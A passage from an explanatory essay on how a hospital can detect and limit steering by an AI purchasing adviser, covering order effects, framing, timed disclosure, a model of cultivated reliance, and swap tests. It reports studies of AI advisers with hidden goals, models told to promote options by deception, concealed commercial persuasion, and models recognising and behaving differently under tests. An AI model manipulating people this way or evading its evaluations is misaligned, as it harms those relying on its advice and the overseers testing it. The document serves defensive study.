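The effect varies with how much voters know. Freeder and colleagues found it was largest for obscure offices such as treasurer and clerk, and smaller and statistically insignificant for prominent ones such as mayor. Ho and Imai (2008) found the largest gains, about three points, in nonpartisan races, where voters have no party label to go by. Some researchers doubt that being listed first helps in general. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, updated in October 2026, describes a study by Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen of California's 1998 general election, in which some candidates lost votes by being listed first, and those listed last gained as often as those listed first. The hospital should probably worry more about the order of a long list of small purchases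 that members barely read than about the order of options in a major purchase.

Readers may also infer something from the order of the options. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (2025) examined North Carolina ballots on which some contests showed candidates' parties and others didn't. Voters seem to have assumed that the parties came in the same order throughout. When the order flipped, an estimated 12.0% of Democratic partisans and 15.4% of Republican partisans voted for the wrong candidate. A committee used to seeing the recommended option at the top could make the same mistake if the adviser changed the order.

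#### Search rankings

Experiments with search engines have found much larger effects. The original study, Epstein and Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, used 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated one of its experiments with new candidates and tested remedies, with 3,600 participants in all. Participants had up to 15 minutes to research the two main candidates in Britain's 2015 election on a mock search engine. Everyone had access to the same 30 results, half favouring each candidate, but for some people all 15 results favouring one candidate came first.

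When search results were ordered to favour one candidate, the number of people who said they would vote for that candidate rose by 39.0%, or from 100 supporters before the search to 139 after it. A banner warning of the bias reduced the rise to 22.1%, and labelling each result as well reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates prevented the effect. Noticing the bias did not by itself protect people. Among those given no warning, the 8.1% who showed that they had noticed it moved further towards the favoured candidate than everyone else did.

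Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) question whether order itself causes the shift in opinion in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. In a preregistered experiment on five debated topics, they showed people with mild opinions one page of ten search results, with equal numbers on each side, and varied which side came first. The order did not affect how far opinions moved. An exploratory analysis suggested that people instead adopted the majority view among the results they had read.

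The two findings are consistent. The 2017 experiment showed six results on each of five pages, so anyone who stopped after two pages of the biased list had seen only one side. If order matters because it determines what people read, it will matter little in a five-finding report that everyone finishes, but a great deal in an appendix of all 40 findings.

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the work to topics other than elections, with 1,137 Americans. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) found that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced larger shifts. *Multiple Platforms Effect* (Epstein et al., 2025) showed people biased content on simulated versions of Google, Amazon's Alexa and X, in random order. Votes for the favoured candidate were 42.4% above their starting level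 after one platform, 56.5% after two and 66.7% after three. A hospital that consults three AI systems gets little protection from steering if all three raise the same topics.

Epstein worked on all of these experiments except the one by Draws and colleagues, so more independent replications would be valuable. The participants also had little at stake and knew little about the candidates, unlike a committee spending its own budget.

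AI assistants go further than rankings because they often give one answer and then suggest what to ask next. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein et al., 2022) reports three experiments on the influence of systems that reply with a single answer. There is less research on suggested questions. Epstein's 2023 Senate testimony, *America's Digital Shield*, included a then-unpublished manuscript on how search suggestions can affect opinions and votes.

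### Taking the agenda away from the adviser

The most direct remedy is for the committee to write the questions before the adviser starts its research. The adviser can still influence the questions if members ask it what to ask or click on the follow-up questions it suggests. A vague question also gives it some control. If asked "Is it safe?", the adviser can choose whether to discuss false alarms, electrical faults or infections. The committee can avoid this by asking a specific question, such as "How many false alarms per patient per day?" The hospital could turn off suggested questions and collect ideas from nurses and technicians instead.

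Using the same list of topics for every purchase fixes the meeting's agenda, so the adviser cannot drop an awkward subject. But suppliers learn what is on the list. A manufacturer that knows the hospital always asks about purchase price and training time can cut both and recover the money through expensive spare parts.

The hospital can either randomise or rotate the order of the options. Center for Civic Design's *Best Practices Ballot Order* (2025) lists both among the methods that American states use. A single random draw gives every option the same chance of coming first, but whichever comes first still has the advantage. Freeder and colleagues measured their effect in elections with a random order. Rotation gives different readers different orders, so with nine members and three options, each option would come first for three members and the advantages would roughly cancel. Rotation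 also makes lists harder to use. *Position Effects With Party Column Ballots* quotes a judge's remark that voters want to find their candidates with reasonable speed. Giving each option a fixed letter would help members discuss a list they see in different orders.

An adviser can defeat both methods by adding near-copies of its favourite. If the options are the device, a rival and no purchase, the device comes first a third of the time, but if the adviser lists three versions of the device, one of them comes first three times in five. Near-copies can also cause confusion. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, the incumbent Dan Sullivan faced a challenger called Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., and MIT Election Lab notes that the state's rotating order could put the two names next to each other. The hospital should group versions of the same product and let members choose a version only after they have chosen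 the product.

The committee can keep voting order from affecting the result by comparing every pair of options. In the nine-member example, this would show that the trial beats both alternatives. In the three-member example, it would show the cycle, which the committee could settle by a method agreed in advance. Five options would need ten votes, though members could rank all five once and let a program do the comparisons. However, *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* finds that some voters rank in patterns, such as straight down the page, which can affect results even when the ballot order is fully random. Comparing every pair also doesn't stop an adviser from adding a new option to create a cycle where there was a clear winner.

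A duty to name omitted options weakens the take-it-or-leave-it offer. The adviser would have to list the alternatives it considered and explain why it left each one out, and any member could put one back. But the adviser could comply by listing only the least attractive version of each alternative, such as a trial too short to measure anything, or it could avoid looking for alternatives so that it had none to list. The hospital can reduce both problems by requiring the list to include doing nothing, a smaller purchase and a delay, and by letting staff add options without the adviser's approval.

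### Dangers that nobody asked about

An adviser that may answer only the committee's questions can't steer the decision by changing the subject. But like a fixed form, this rule keeps out warnings about problems the committee didn't think to ask about, such as the device interfering with infusion pumps.

Banning an adviser from raising new topics can easily cost more than the steering it prevents. Suppose that allowing new topics would lead to 10 bad decisions in every 100 purchases, each costing £50,000, for a total of £500,000. If each danger the adviser failed to mention would cost £1 million, a ban would be worthwhile only if such dangers arose in fewer than one purchase in 200. A hospital can't know these figures precisely, but for equipment that keeps patients alive, it would be reckless to assume that dangers it didn't ask about are that rare.

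A better rule would let the adviser report a danger to the safety officer, who already receives facts that don't fit the form. The officer could then require an answer to the same question for every option, including the current equipment. If the adviser reports that a rival's monitor interferes with infusion pumps, the committee would also learn whether the adviser's favourite does. The adviser could still steer by searching hardest for dangers that affect only the rival, so someone else should search the records for dangers in the option it favours.

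## Control over emphasis, timing and reliance under fixed rules

Even after the hospital has fixed the questions, the options and their order, its AI adviser can still choose how to word an answer and when to deliver it. Over many consultations, the adviser can also lead staff to depend on it.

### One finding in several forms

The rare complication mentioned earlier affects 2 in 1,000 patients without the device and 1 in 1,000 with it. The adviser could truthfully describe this effect in several ways.

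| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Relative risk | The device halves the risk |
| Absolute risk | The device lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | The hospital has to monitor 1,000 patients to spare one |
| Gain wording | The share of patients who avoid the complication rises from 99.8% to 99.9% |

Suppose the device also raises the rate of skin injuries from 1 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000. An adviser trying to sell the device could report that it halves one risk and raises another by 0.1 percentage points, although the two changes are the same size.

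The adviser can also choose which patients a figure describes. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* gives the example of a treatment that cuts everyone's risk by 25%. Overall, doctors would have to treat 50 patients to prevent one bad outcome, but the number is 20 among high-risk patients and 100 among typical ones.

Wording can change decisions even when the numbers stay the same. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarises research showing that people tend to prefer a certain outcome when options are described as gains and to take more risks when they are described as losses. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. With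 the programmes described this way, 72% chose the certain one, but only 22% did when the same programmes were described by how many people would die.

More information may weaken the effect of gain and loss wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students could open cards with further facts before choosing. The wording produced a 19-point difference in decisions when students opened one card or none, and no clear difference when they opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful anyway. Extra facts did not reliably prevent the effect in language models. When models could open cards, the gap was within 10 points in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. If a hospital has an AI system read the report for the committee, the system could therefore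 pass on the effect of the wording.

### Emphasis in AI-written text

Language models change emphasis even when nobody asks them to. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries by four older models changed the overall sentiment of the source in about 22% of cases. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with human ones. The models' summaries often contained more framing, and rates were elevated in science and public health.

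These changes can affect what people buy. In a test described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The researchers had picked summaries that changed the sentiment drastically, so the figures don't show how much reframing usually affects buyers. The university's announcement describes customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%.

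*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which varied only how an AI presented the same evidence and recommendation. In it, 240 American investors ranked three comparable stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI adapted its emphasis to a participant's values and circumstances, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise. Participants noticed the tailoring and said the AI influenced them more, but didn't rate it as more trustworthy or correct. Matching the AI's conversational style to their personality had no reliable effect. Tailoring the emphasis had no detectable effect on how likely participants said they were to invest in each stock, so it may have changed rankings mostly because the options were close.

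Warmth and forceful language seem less useful to a persuader. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people judged a flood-risk budget with an AI assistant's help, and the neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal references made it less persuasive. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, neutral explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, but the most forceful explanations brought no further increase. A rule that bans only flattery and emotional language would therefore leave an adviser with its more effective methods.

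Evidence from real purchases is less clear. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly varied the review summaries 152,634 shoppers saw on an Asian car website. Leaving the weaknesses out of an unlabelled summary slightly increased requests for dealer appointments but had no detectable effect on sales. A summary that included the weaknesses led to fewer sales when it was labelled as written by AI than when it had no label. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers assumed the AI had read many reviews and so took the weaknesses more seriously. Only about one shopper in 1,000 bought a car, so the sales results rest on small numbers.

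The hospital can limit the adviser's control over emphasis by requiring it to state every finding in several forms, using the same forms for benefits and harms. *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research* explains that relative figures need absolute ones beside them because a relative figure shows the strength of an association, but not how much difference a treatment makes. The main drawback is length, since five findings in four forms make 20 statements. The "*x* in 1,000" wording suggested earlier for the fixed form is shorter and lets readers work out the other forms, though some won't.

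Telling the adviser to be neutral is less dependable. Researchers at UC San Diego tested 18 ways of reducing distortions in AI-written text, and none worked for every model and task. The hospital can also withhold information about committee members from the adviser. This stops the adviser from tailoring its messages to them, but it also can't adjust its explanation for a finance director who has never seen a ward monitor.

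### Reporting when the results look good

Suppose one ward uses the device for a year while a similar ward does not, and each month one of them has fewer emergencies. If the device has no effect, each month is like a coin toss. An adviser that must report after 12 months has a 39% chance of finding that the ward with the device did better in more months than the other ward. If the adviser can report as soon as that ward is ahead, and otherwise say nothing, it has a 77% chance of being able to send a favourable report that is true when sent.

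*Optional stopping* means using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting or reporting data. It undermines formal statistical tests. A standard test wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If researchers check ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first positive result, the error rate rises to about 19%.

A committee should give good news less weight if it knows the adviser chose the date. Suppose a good device wins 60% of months, a bad one wins 50%, and the committee starts with a 0.3 probability that the device is good. If the date was fixed in advance, learning that the device is ahead should raise that probability to 0.42. If the adviser waited for a lead, the same news should raise it to only 0.33. The committee could avoid this by asking for the result of every month so far. Those results carry the same weight whatever made the adviser stop, provided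 it isn't holding back later ones.

### When a sender gains by delaying news

An adviser that keeps monitoring a device after the purchase can steer decisions by choosing when to report changes. *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion* (2025) studies a sender that can't lie but can release good news quickly and bad news slowly. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) works out the best timing for a sender that commits to a rule the reader knows. In his main example, a worker stops to check email once the chance that a message has arrived is high enough, and someone who wants the worker to keep working controls the alert.

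The hospital faces the same problem if its supplier's adviser monitors the device for faults. Suppose faults occur at random, once every ten months on average, and the hospital will keep using the device as long as the chance that it has developed a fault is at most 50%. The supplier wants the hospital to use it for as long as possible. Ely's formulas give the following results.

| Rule for reporting faults | Average time in use |
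|---|---|
| Never report them | 6.9 months |
| Report each one immediately | 10.0 months |
| Report each one with 80% probability | 11.7 months |
| Report each one 6.9 months late | 16.9 months |

If the adviser reports nothing, the chance of a fault reaches 50% after 6.9 months, and the hospital stops using the device. Before then, the hospital would keep the device anyway, so reporting a fault could only cost the supplier money. If the adviser instead reports every fault 6.9 months late, then after the first 6.9 months the hospital can infer from the lack of a report that the device had no fault 6.9 months earlier. This keeps the chance of a fault at exactly 50%, just low enough for the hospital to continue.

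The hospital understands the rule but gains nothing from the reports, because throughout the extra months it is indifferent between keeping the device and stopping. The adviser from the original persuasion example, which sold the device 60% of the time, left the committee in the same position.

*Persuading the Principal to Wait* studies an adviser that wants a decision-maker to act later than it should. If the adviser can commit to a future schedule for releasing information, its best plan is to reveal everything at once after a delay. If it can't commit and its bias is large, it releases information gradually.

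Fixed reporting dates remove most of this control. If the adviser must report the device's condition on the first of every month, a fault goes unreported for about half a month on average instead of 6.9 months. For a trial, the hospital should fix the date of the final report before the trial starts. If it wants the option to buy early, it must demand stronger evidence at each check. With ten checks, the test's threshold would have to fall from 5% to about 1% to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

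A fixed reporting date delays useful news. If the device does save lives, patients on the other ward go without it until that date. Dangers need an exception, so the adviser should immediately tell the safety officer about any event that meets a written threshold, such as two injuries in a month. The same threshold should apply to the current equipment. Even with a well-written exception, the hospital gets bad news sooner than good, so it may reject a useful device after an unlucky month.

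### When reliance grows with use

A committee that buys one monitoring system every ten years has little chance to develop a habit of following its adviser. A purchasing manager who consults it every day does. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this happens. At each round *t*, the manager follows the advice with probability *ε*ₜ and otherwise does what they would have done alone:

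$$P(x_{t+1}) = \varepsilon_t\,A(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, m_t) + (1-\varepsilon_t)\,H(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$$

Here *x* is the state of affairs and *m* is the adviser's message. *H* gives the probability of each possible next state if the manager acts alone, and *A* gives it if the manager follows the message. The second equation describes how reliance changes:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

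A share *δ* of the manager's reliance fades each round. The message adds an amount that depends on *η*, the message's power to build dependence, and 1 − *ε*ₜ, the room left for reliance to grow. Oberman's example is a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

#### When cultivating reliance pays

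Oberman assumes that the adviser earns approval for each message, and that people who rely on it more give higher ratings. It can either give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or send a slightly less useful message that cultivates reliance, perhaps by flattering the manager. Cultivating costs *c* in approval now, and each unit of reliance adds *α* in every later round. The adviser values approval in the next round at *γ* times approval now, so *γ* measures its patience. Cultivation pays if

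$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

In Oberman's example, *α* is 1, *c* is 0.1, *η* is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold is about 0.91. An adviser with a *γ* of 0.95 is patient enough. If the relationship never ended, it would cultivate for 64 rounds, until the manager followed it about 47% of the time, and then stop because further gains would no longer be worth it.

Now suppose the manager's reliance returns to zero at the end of every session. One cultivating message in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. After discounting, those additions total 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round one. The best strategy therefore includes some cultivation in 16-round sessions but none in 15-round ones, even though the adviser's goals are the same in both.

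Checking messages one at a time would not reveal the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the manager would have done anyway. Testing the adviser's influence on its first day would not reveal it either, because that influence grows afterwards.

#### What caps and resets achieve

A fixed cap on *ε* limits how much control the manager can lose from then on. In Oberman's simplest example, a cap of 20% means the manager's own choice prevails at least 80% of the time. But the adviser still gains by cultivating reliance up to the cap, and the cap doesn't reverse decisions already made. Suppose one contract would tie the hospital permanently to a supplier, and each month the adviser has a 5% chance of getting the manager to sign it. The chance that the manager has signed within 50 months is 92%.

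Frequent enough resets remove the AI's incentive to cultivate the manager's trust, but they don't reverse past decisions or limit influence within a session, which can be large if the manager starts out trusting.

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but in the model the reset returns the manager's reliance to its starting level. Clearing the software's memory wouldn't clear the manager's habit of relying on it, so cultivating that habit could still benefit the adviser in later sessions. Training the adviser to value only the current session would remove that incentive, much as episodic rewards keep a low-bandwidth oracle from spreading a harmful message over several answers. A supplier could restore the incentive by keeping whichever version of its adviser led the most hospitals to renew their contracts.

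#### Limits of the model

In Oberman's model, the manager either follows the advice or ignores it. The model omits people who reason from the advice, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. The committee often uses a report in this way. Oberman shows that a reader who can do this keeps at least as much control as one who can't, but leaves open whether that control falls steadily as reliance grows.

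The model also uses a single number for reliance, though a manager might trust the adviser about prices but not about safety. It leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise. Its guarantees cover only one relationship, but the officials who enforce a cap may also rely on AI.

The numbers are illustrative, and the assumed link between reliance and approval needs evidence. The investors who moved towards the AI's ranking didn't rate it more highly. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, in which some acted as advisers and the others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those deciding preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's, but neither source of advice changed how much they gave. Both experiments involved a single conversation, so they provide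 little evidence about habits that form over months. If the link is weak, training on approval gives an adviser less incentive to cultivate reliance than Oberman's example suggests.

#### Limiting reliance in practice

A drawback of short sessions without memory is that the adviser forgets everything each evening, so staff have to explain again that Ward 6 had a faulty sensor last month. The hospital could keep such facts in a shared file that staff write and the adviser can read but not change. The file should leave out the manager's preferences and past conversations, which would help the adviser build a relationship with the manager.

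The hospital could cap the adviser's influence by making the manager take a random share of decisions without advice. Suppose the manager is right 80% of the time alone and 90% of the time when following the adviser. Withholding advice from one decision in five guarantees that influence can't exceed 80%, and leads to two more mistakes per 100 decisions than always following the adviser. Capping influence at 20% would require withholding advice from four decisions in five, which leads to eight more mistakes. The looser cap is easier to justify for routine orders, and it gives the manager regular practice at deciding alone, which clearing the adviser's memory can't do.

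## Testing whether an adviser keeps to its rule

Anyone can see whether a report has an empty field or a sixth finding. To detect steering, the hospital has to compare what the adviser writes when it stands to gain from one decision with what it writes when it stands to gain from another, because an honest adviser and a steering one can send the same report.

### What the test looks for

Let *F* be the facts in the file, *I* the adviser's interest in the decision, and *M* the message it sends. If the adviser is outcome-blind, then for every file *f* and every message *m*,

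$$P(M = m \mid F = f,\ I = \text{buy}) = P(M = m \mid F = f,\ I = \text{refuse})$$

Statisticians call this *conditional independence* and write it *M* ⊥ *I* | *F*. It means that someone who already knows the file learns nothing about the adviser's interest from the report. The adviser may still send different reports on the same file, as long as the probability of each report doesn't depend on which decision the adviser would gain from.

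The facts have to stay fixed because an adviser's interests are often correlated with them. If a manufacturer's adviser praises the manufacturer's device more than other advisers do, the adviser could be steering, or the device could be better.

### The swap test

In a *swap test*, testers give the adviser the same file many times but reverse the adviser's stake in half of the runs, chosen at random. In one half, the adviser's supplier makes the device. In the other, the supplier makes the equipment that the hospital would keep if it refused the device. Each run uses a fresh copy of the adviser with no memory of the other runs. A swap test changes only the stake, unlike the paired prompts described earlier, which change what the user asks for.

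The testers then compare the two piles of reports. They could count the favourable findings in each pile, shuffle the reports between the piles thousands of times, and see how often shuffling produces a gap as large as the original one. Counting would miss differences in wording or order, so they could also ask someone who knows the file to guess the stake behind each report. Someone guessing at random would get 60 or more right out of 100 only about 3% of the time.

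Testers need far fewer reports to detect the effect of an adviser's stake if they reverse the stake than if they remove it. Suppose most findings favour buying in 40% of reports when the adviser has no stake, 55% when it gains from a sale, and 25% when it gains from a refusal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 55% at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 173 reports in each group. They would need about 41 in each group to detect the difference between 55% and 25%.

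Language models also vary from run to run even when the stake stays the same, so testers have to measure that variation too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) does this in a test of gain and loss wording. Changing the wording altered a model's recommendation in 32% of 6,644 cases, substantially more than repeating the same wording did. In 98% of the cases that changed, "uncertain" was one of the answers, so testers who recorded only "buy" and "refuse" would have missed nearly all of these changes.

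Testers can also keep the stake fixed and change what they tell the adviser about its reader. In the earlier persuasion example, an adviser that aimed for sales gave favourable reports to 43% of bad devices when the committee's threshold was 0.5, and to 11% when it was 0.8. An outcome-blind adviser would give them at the same rate at both thresholds. About 29 reports on bad devices at each threshold would be enough to detect the difference between 43% and 11% 80% of the time.

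### Testing a random draw

If the adviser is supposed to draw its five findings at random, testers already know how often each kind of report should appear, so they need only one pile of reports. All five findings favour buying in 1.3% of honest draws. One such report in ten would not be very suspicious, since it would happen by chance 12% of the time. Two or more would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time.

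A more careful adviser would never send five favourable findings, and might only raise the share of reports with a favourable majority from 40% to 55%. Testers would need nearly 90 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If the adviser followed its rule, about 36 of 90 reports should have a favourable majority, and testers could treat 46 or more as evidence of steering.

Software can write 90 reports on a saved file in an afternoon, but a hospital that buys one monitoring system every ten years would need about 900 years to collect 90 reports on real purchases. The public lottery described earlier is a better safeguard for real purchases.

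### Giving the adviser a stake

Giving an adviser a stake by telling it which decision to promote can be misleading. In *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, Li (2026) ran a swap test on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with 25 invented choices, such as between a language course with more live lessons and one with more exercises. The user said that both features mattered equally. Li secretly instructed the model to promote one option, by deception if necessary, and switched which option that was in half the runs. Each answer scored +1 if it recommended the option the model was told to promote, −1 if it recommended the other, and 0 if it recommended neither. A model that always picked the same option would therefore average zero, however strong its preference.

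| How the instructions reached the model | Favoured option | Other option | No choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 14.8% | 30.4% | 54.8% | −0.16 |
| Through two other AI steps | 26.0% | 6.4% | 67.6% | +0.20 |

When the model received the instructions directly, its advice leaned against the option it was supposed to promote. In the other version, one step turned the instructions into a motive, and a second rewrote the motive to remove deception and pressure. The model that answered the user never received the original instructions, yet its advice leaned towards the favoured option. Li can't say which part of the process caused the reversal, and the people or programs that scored the answers may have known which option each run was meant to promote. Still, a hospital might wrongly conclude that the whole system was safe if it tested only the final model, by telling it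 outright to sell the device.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) gives another reason to test the whole system. A shopping assistant can ask customers only about a feature on which the sponsored product does well. A separate program that has no information about the sponsor then recommends that product because it fits the customer's answers. Changing which product is sponsored would change the questions, but a test of the recommending program alone would not detect the sponsor's influence.

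Some preferences come from training, and describing a new supplier won't reverse them. Testers can instead swap the names throughout the file, so that each device's results appear under the other's name. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) used a similar method on skincare products. Each list contained one real brand and nine invented ones, with only the names differing. Three models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, although nobody had given them a reason to promote it.

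### Testing readers

A swap test shows whether the adviser's reports change, but not whether the change affects anyone's decision. To find out, the hospital could recruit staff from similar hospitals and divide them at random into three groups. The first group would read the full file of 40 findings, the second a report from an adviser that gains from a sale, and the third a report from an adviser that gains from a refusal.

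Suppose 30% of those who read the full file would buy the device. If 50% of each of the other two groups would buy it, the five-finding format is misleading readers but the stake makes no difference. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would buy it, the stake matters as well. The hospital couldn't separate these two effects if it compared the full file with only one report. It should also shuffle the full file for each reader so that the effects of order average out.

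#### Advisers with hidden goals

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) compared neutral advisers with ones that had a hidden goal. Each of the 233 participants was given three imaginary problems, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

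All the advisers ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. Another earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and nothing for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants moved to a harmful option, including from one harmful option to another.

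| Adviser | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The test needs a neutral adviser for comparison. Without one, testers might attribute all of the 61% to the hidden goal, although 28% of choices got worse even with the neutral adviser. The list of tactics did not raise these figures, so a hospital that searched its adviser's reports for known tactics could miss most of the danger.

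Readers' opinions of the adviser were a poor guide to whether it was steering them. In the purchase problems, 87% of readers whose adviser had only a hidden goal called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The choices were hypothetical, GPT-4o is now an old model, and the advisers could lie, so the results don't show how much an adviser could influence a hospital committee by choosing among true facts.

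#### Assigning the stake at random

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured steering without needing to know which choice was best. In their experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books picked a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so without any steering people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They chose one 22% of the time with a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, and 61% of the time with a chatbot told to promote them. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance lowered the chatbot's figure to 56%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

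When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 41% of people chose a sponsored book. The researchers also asked people which books the chatbot had favoured. Each person's score was the share of their answers that were right, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 9.5%.

The hospital could copy this design by building a file on five comparable devices and choosing one at random as the supplier's own. If the adviser steered as strongly as the chatbot that hid its intent, a test with about 35 readers would detect the steering 80% of the time.

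#### Choosing the comparison

A test's result depends on what the control group sees instead of the adviser. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their control group read cards slanted towards one side, so the study measures what a conversation adds to a one-sided page, not how far the model moves people compared with a fair summary.

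In the public policy part of the study, 30% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 9% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views. The hospital can't judge an adviser's influence by counting suspicious phrases, so it needs to test both the messages and how they affect readers.

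AI readers would be cheaper than people, but the hospital would have to watch how they act on the advice rather than ask them to judge it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks such as picking the best deal from a list that included a scam. Advice from a malicious model lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average, even though the models could generally tell good advice from bad when asked to rate the same kind of advice.

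### Warning readers during a conversation

Testing before a purchase doesn't help someone who is already talking to a manipulative adviser. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents DISARM, an interface built to warn users during the conversation. After the adviser's third reply, the interface shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tags each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Users can open a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it may be affecting them, and what hidden goal it may serve.

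In the October 2026 study, 488 people asked an AI with a harmful hidden goal for advice on a topic such as managing money. Their beliefs moved towards that goal by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it.

Smith and colleagues warn that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which alerts people to manipulation but also reassures them that it is safe to keep talking. Sometimes the safest choice is to leave, but the study couldn't measure whether people would, because everyone had to send at least seven messages. The interface also lowered users' ratings of the adviser's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52.

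The hospital couldn't use DISARM as it was, because its tags came from the adviser's own record of which tactic it planned to use, and a supplier trying to make a sale is unlikely to provide that record. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges only slightly more than chance would predict, and the judges agreed only moderately with one another. Everyone in the study had a manipulative adviser, so the results don't show how often the warnings would turn people against an honest one. A report that misleads by leaving out false alarms may contain no phrase to highlight.

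### What the tests miss

An adviser that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of ordinary use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best in its family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often mentioned being in a test that the results would be unreliable.

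*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a model's awareness of being tested the blind spot of every behavioural test, but cites a study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. The hospital should still allow for an adviser that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the hospital thinks its adviser is equally likely to be honest or steering, and has a test that catches 80% of steering advisers and clears 95% of honest ones. A pass should raise its confidence that the adviser is honest from 50% to 83%. If half of steering advisers recognise the test and behave honestly during it, a pass should raise that confidence to only 61%. Using real files and mixing tests with ordinary work would make the tests harder to recognise.

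Testers can also only reverse the stakes they think of. An adviser might be indifferent to the device but gain from a ten-year service contract or from being consulted again. But if testers check ten stakes separately at the 5% level, an honest adviser would have a 40% chance of failing at least one test. Lowering the threshold for each test to 0.5% fixes this, but detecting a rise from 40% to 55% would then take about 150 reports instead of nearly 90.

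Neither the swap test nor the comparison with full-file readers can detect bias in the file itself, because both treat the 40 findings as given. If the adviser had already left eight unfavourable findings out of the file before testing, its reports would favour buying whichever stake the testers assigned, and people who read the whole file would also be misled. Such omissions can occur even when nobody intends them. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that an AI search tool named an Estonian supplier in none of six runs when asked in English, and in all six when asked in Estonian. The hospital can extend the swap test by reversing the stake before the adviser starts its search, then comparing the resulting files. It should also have someone else search the same records, since an adviser that always overlooks nurses' complaints would produce the same incomplete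 file under either stake.
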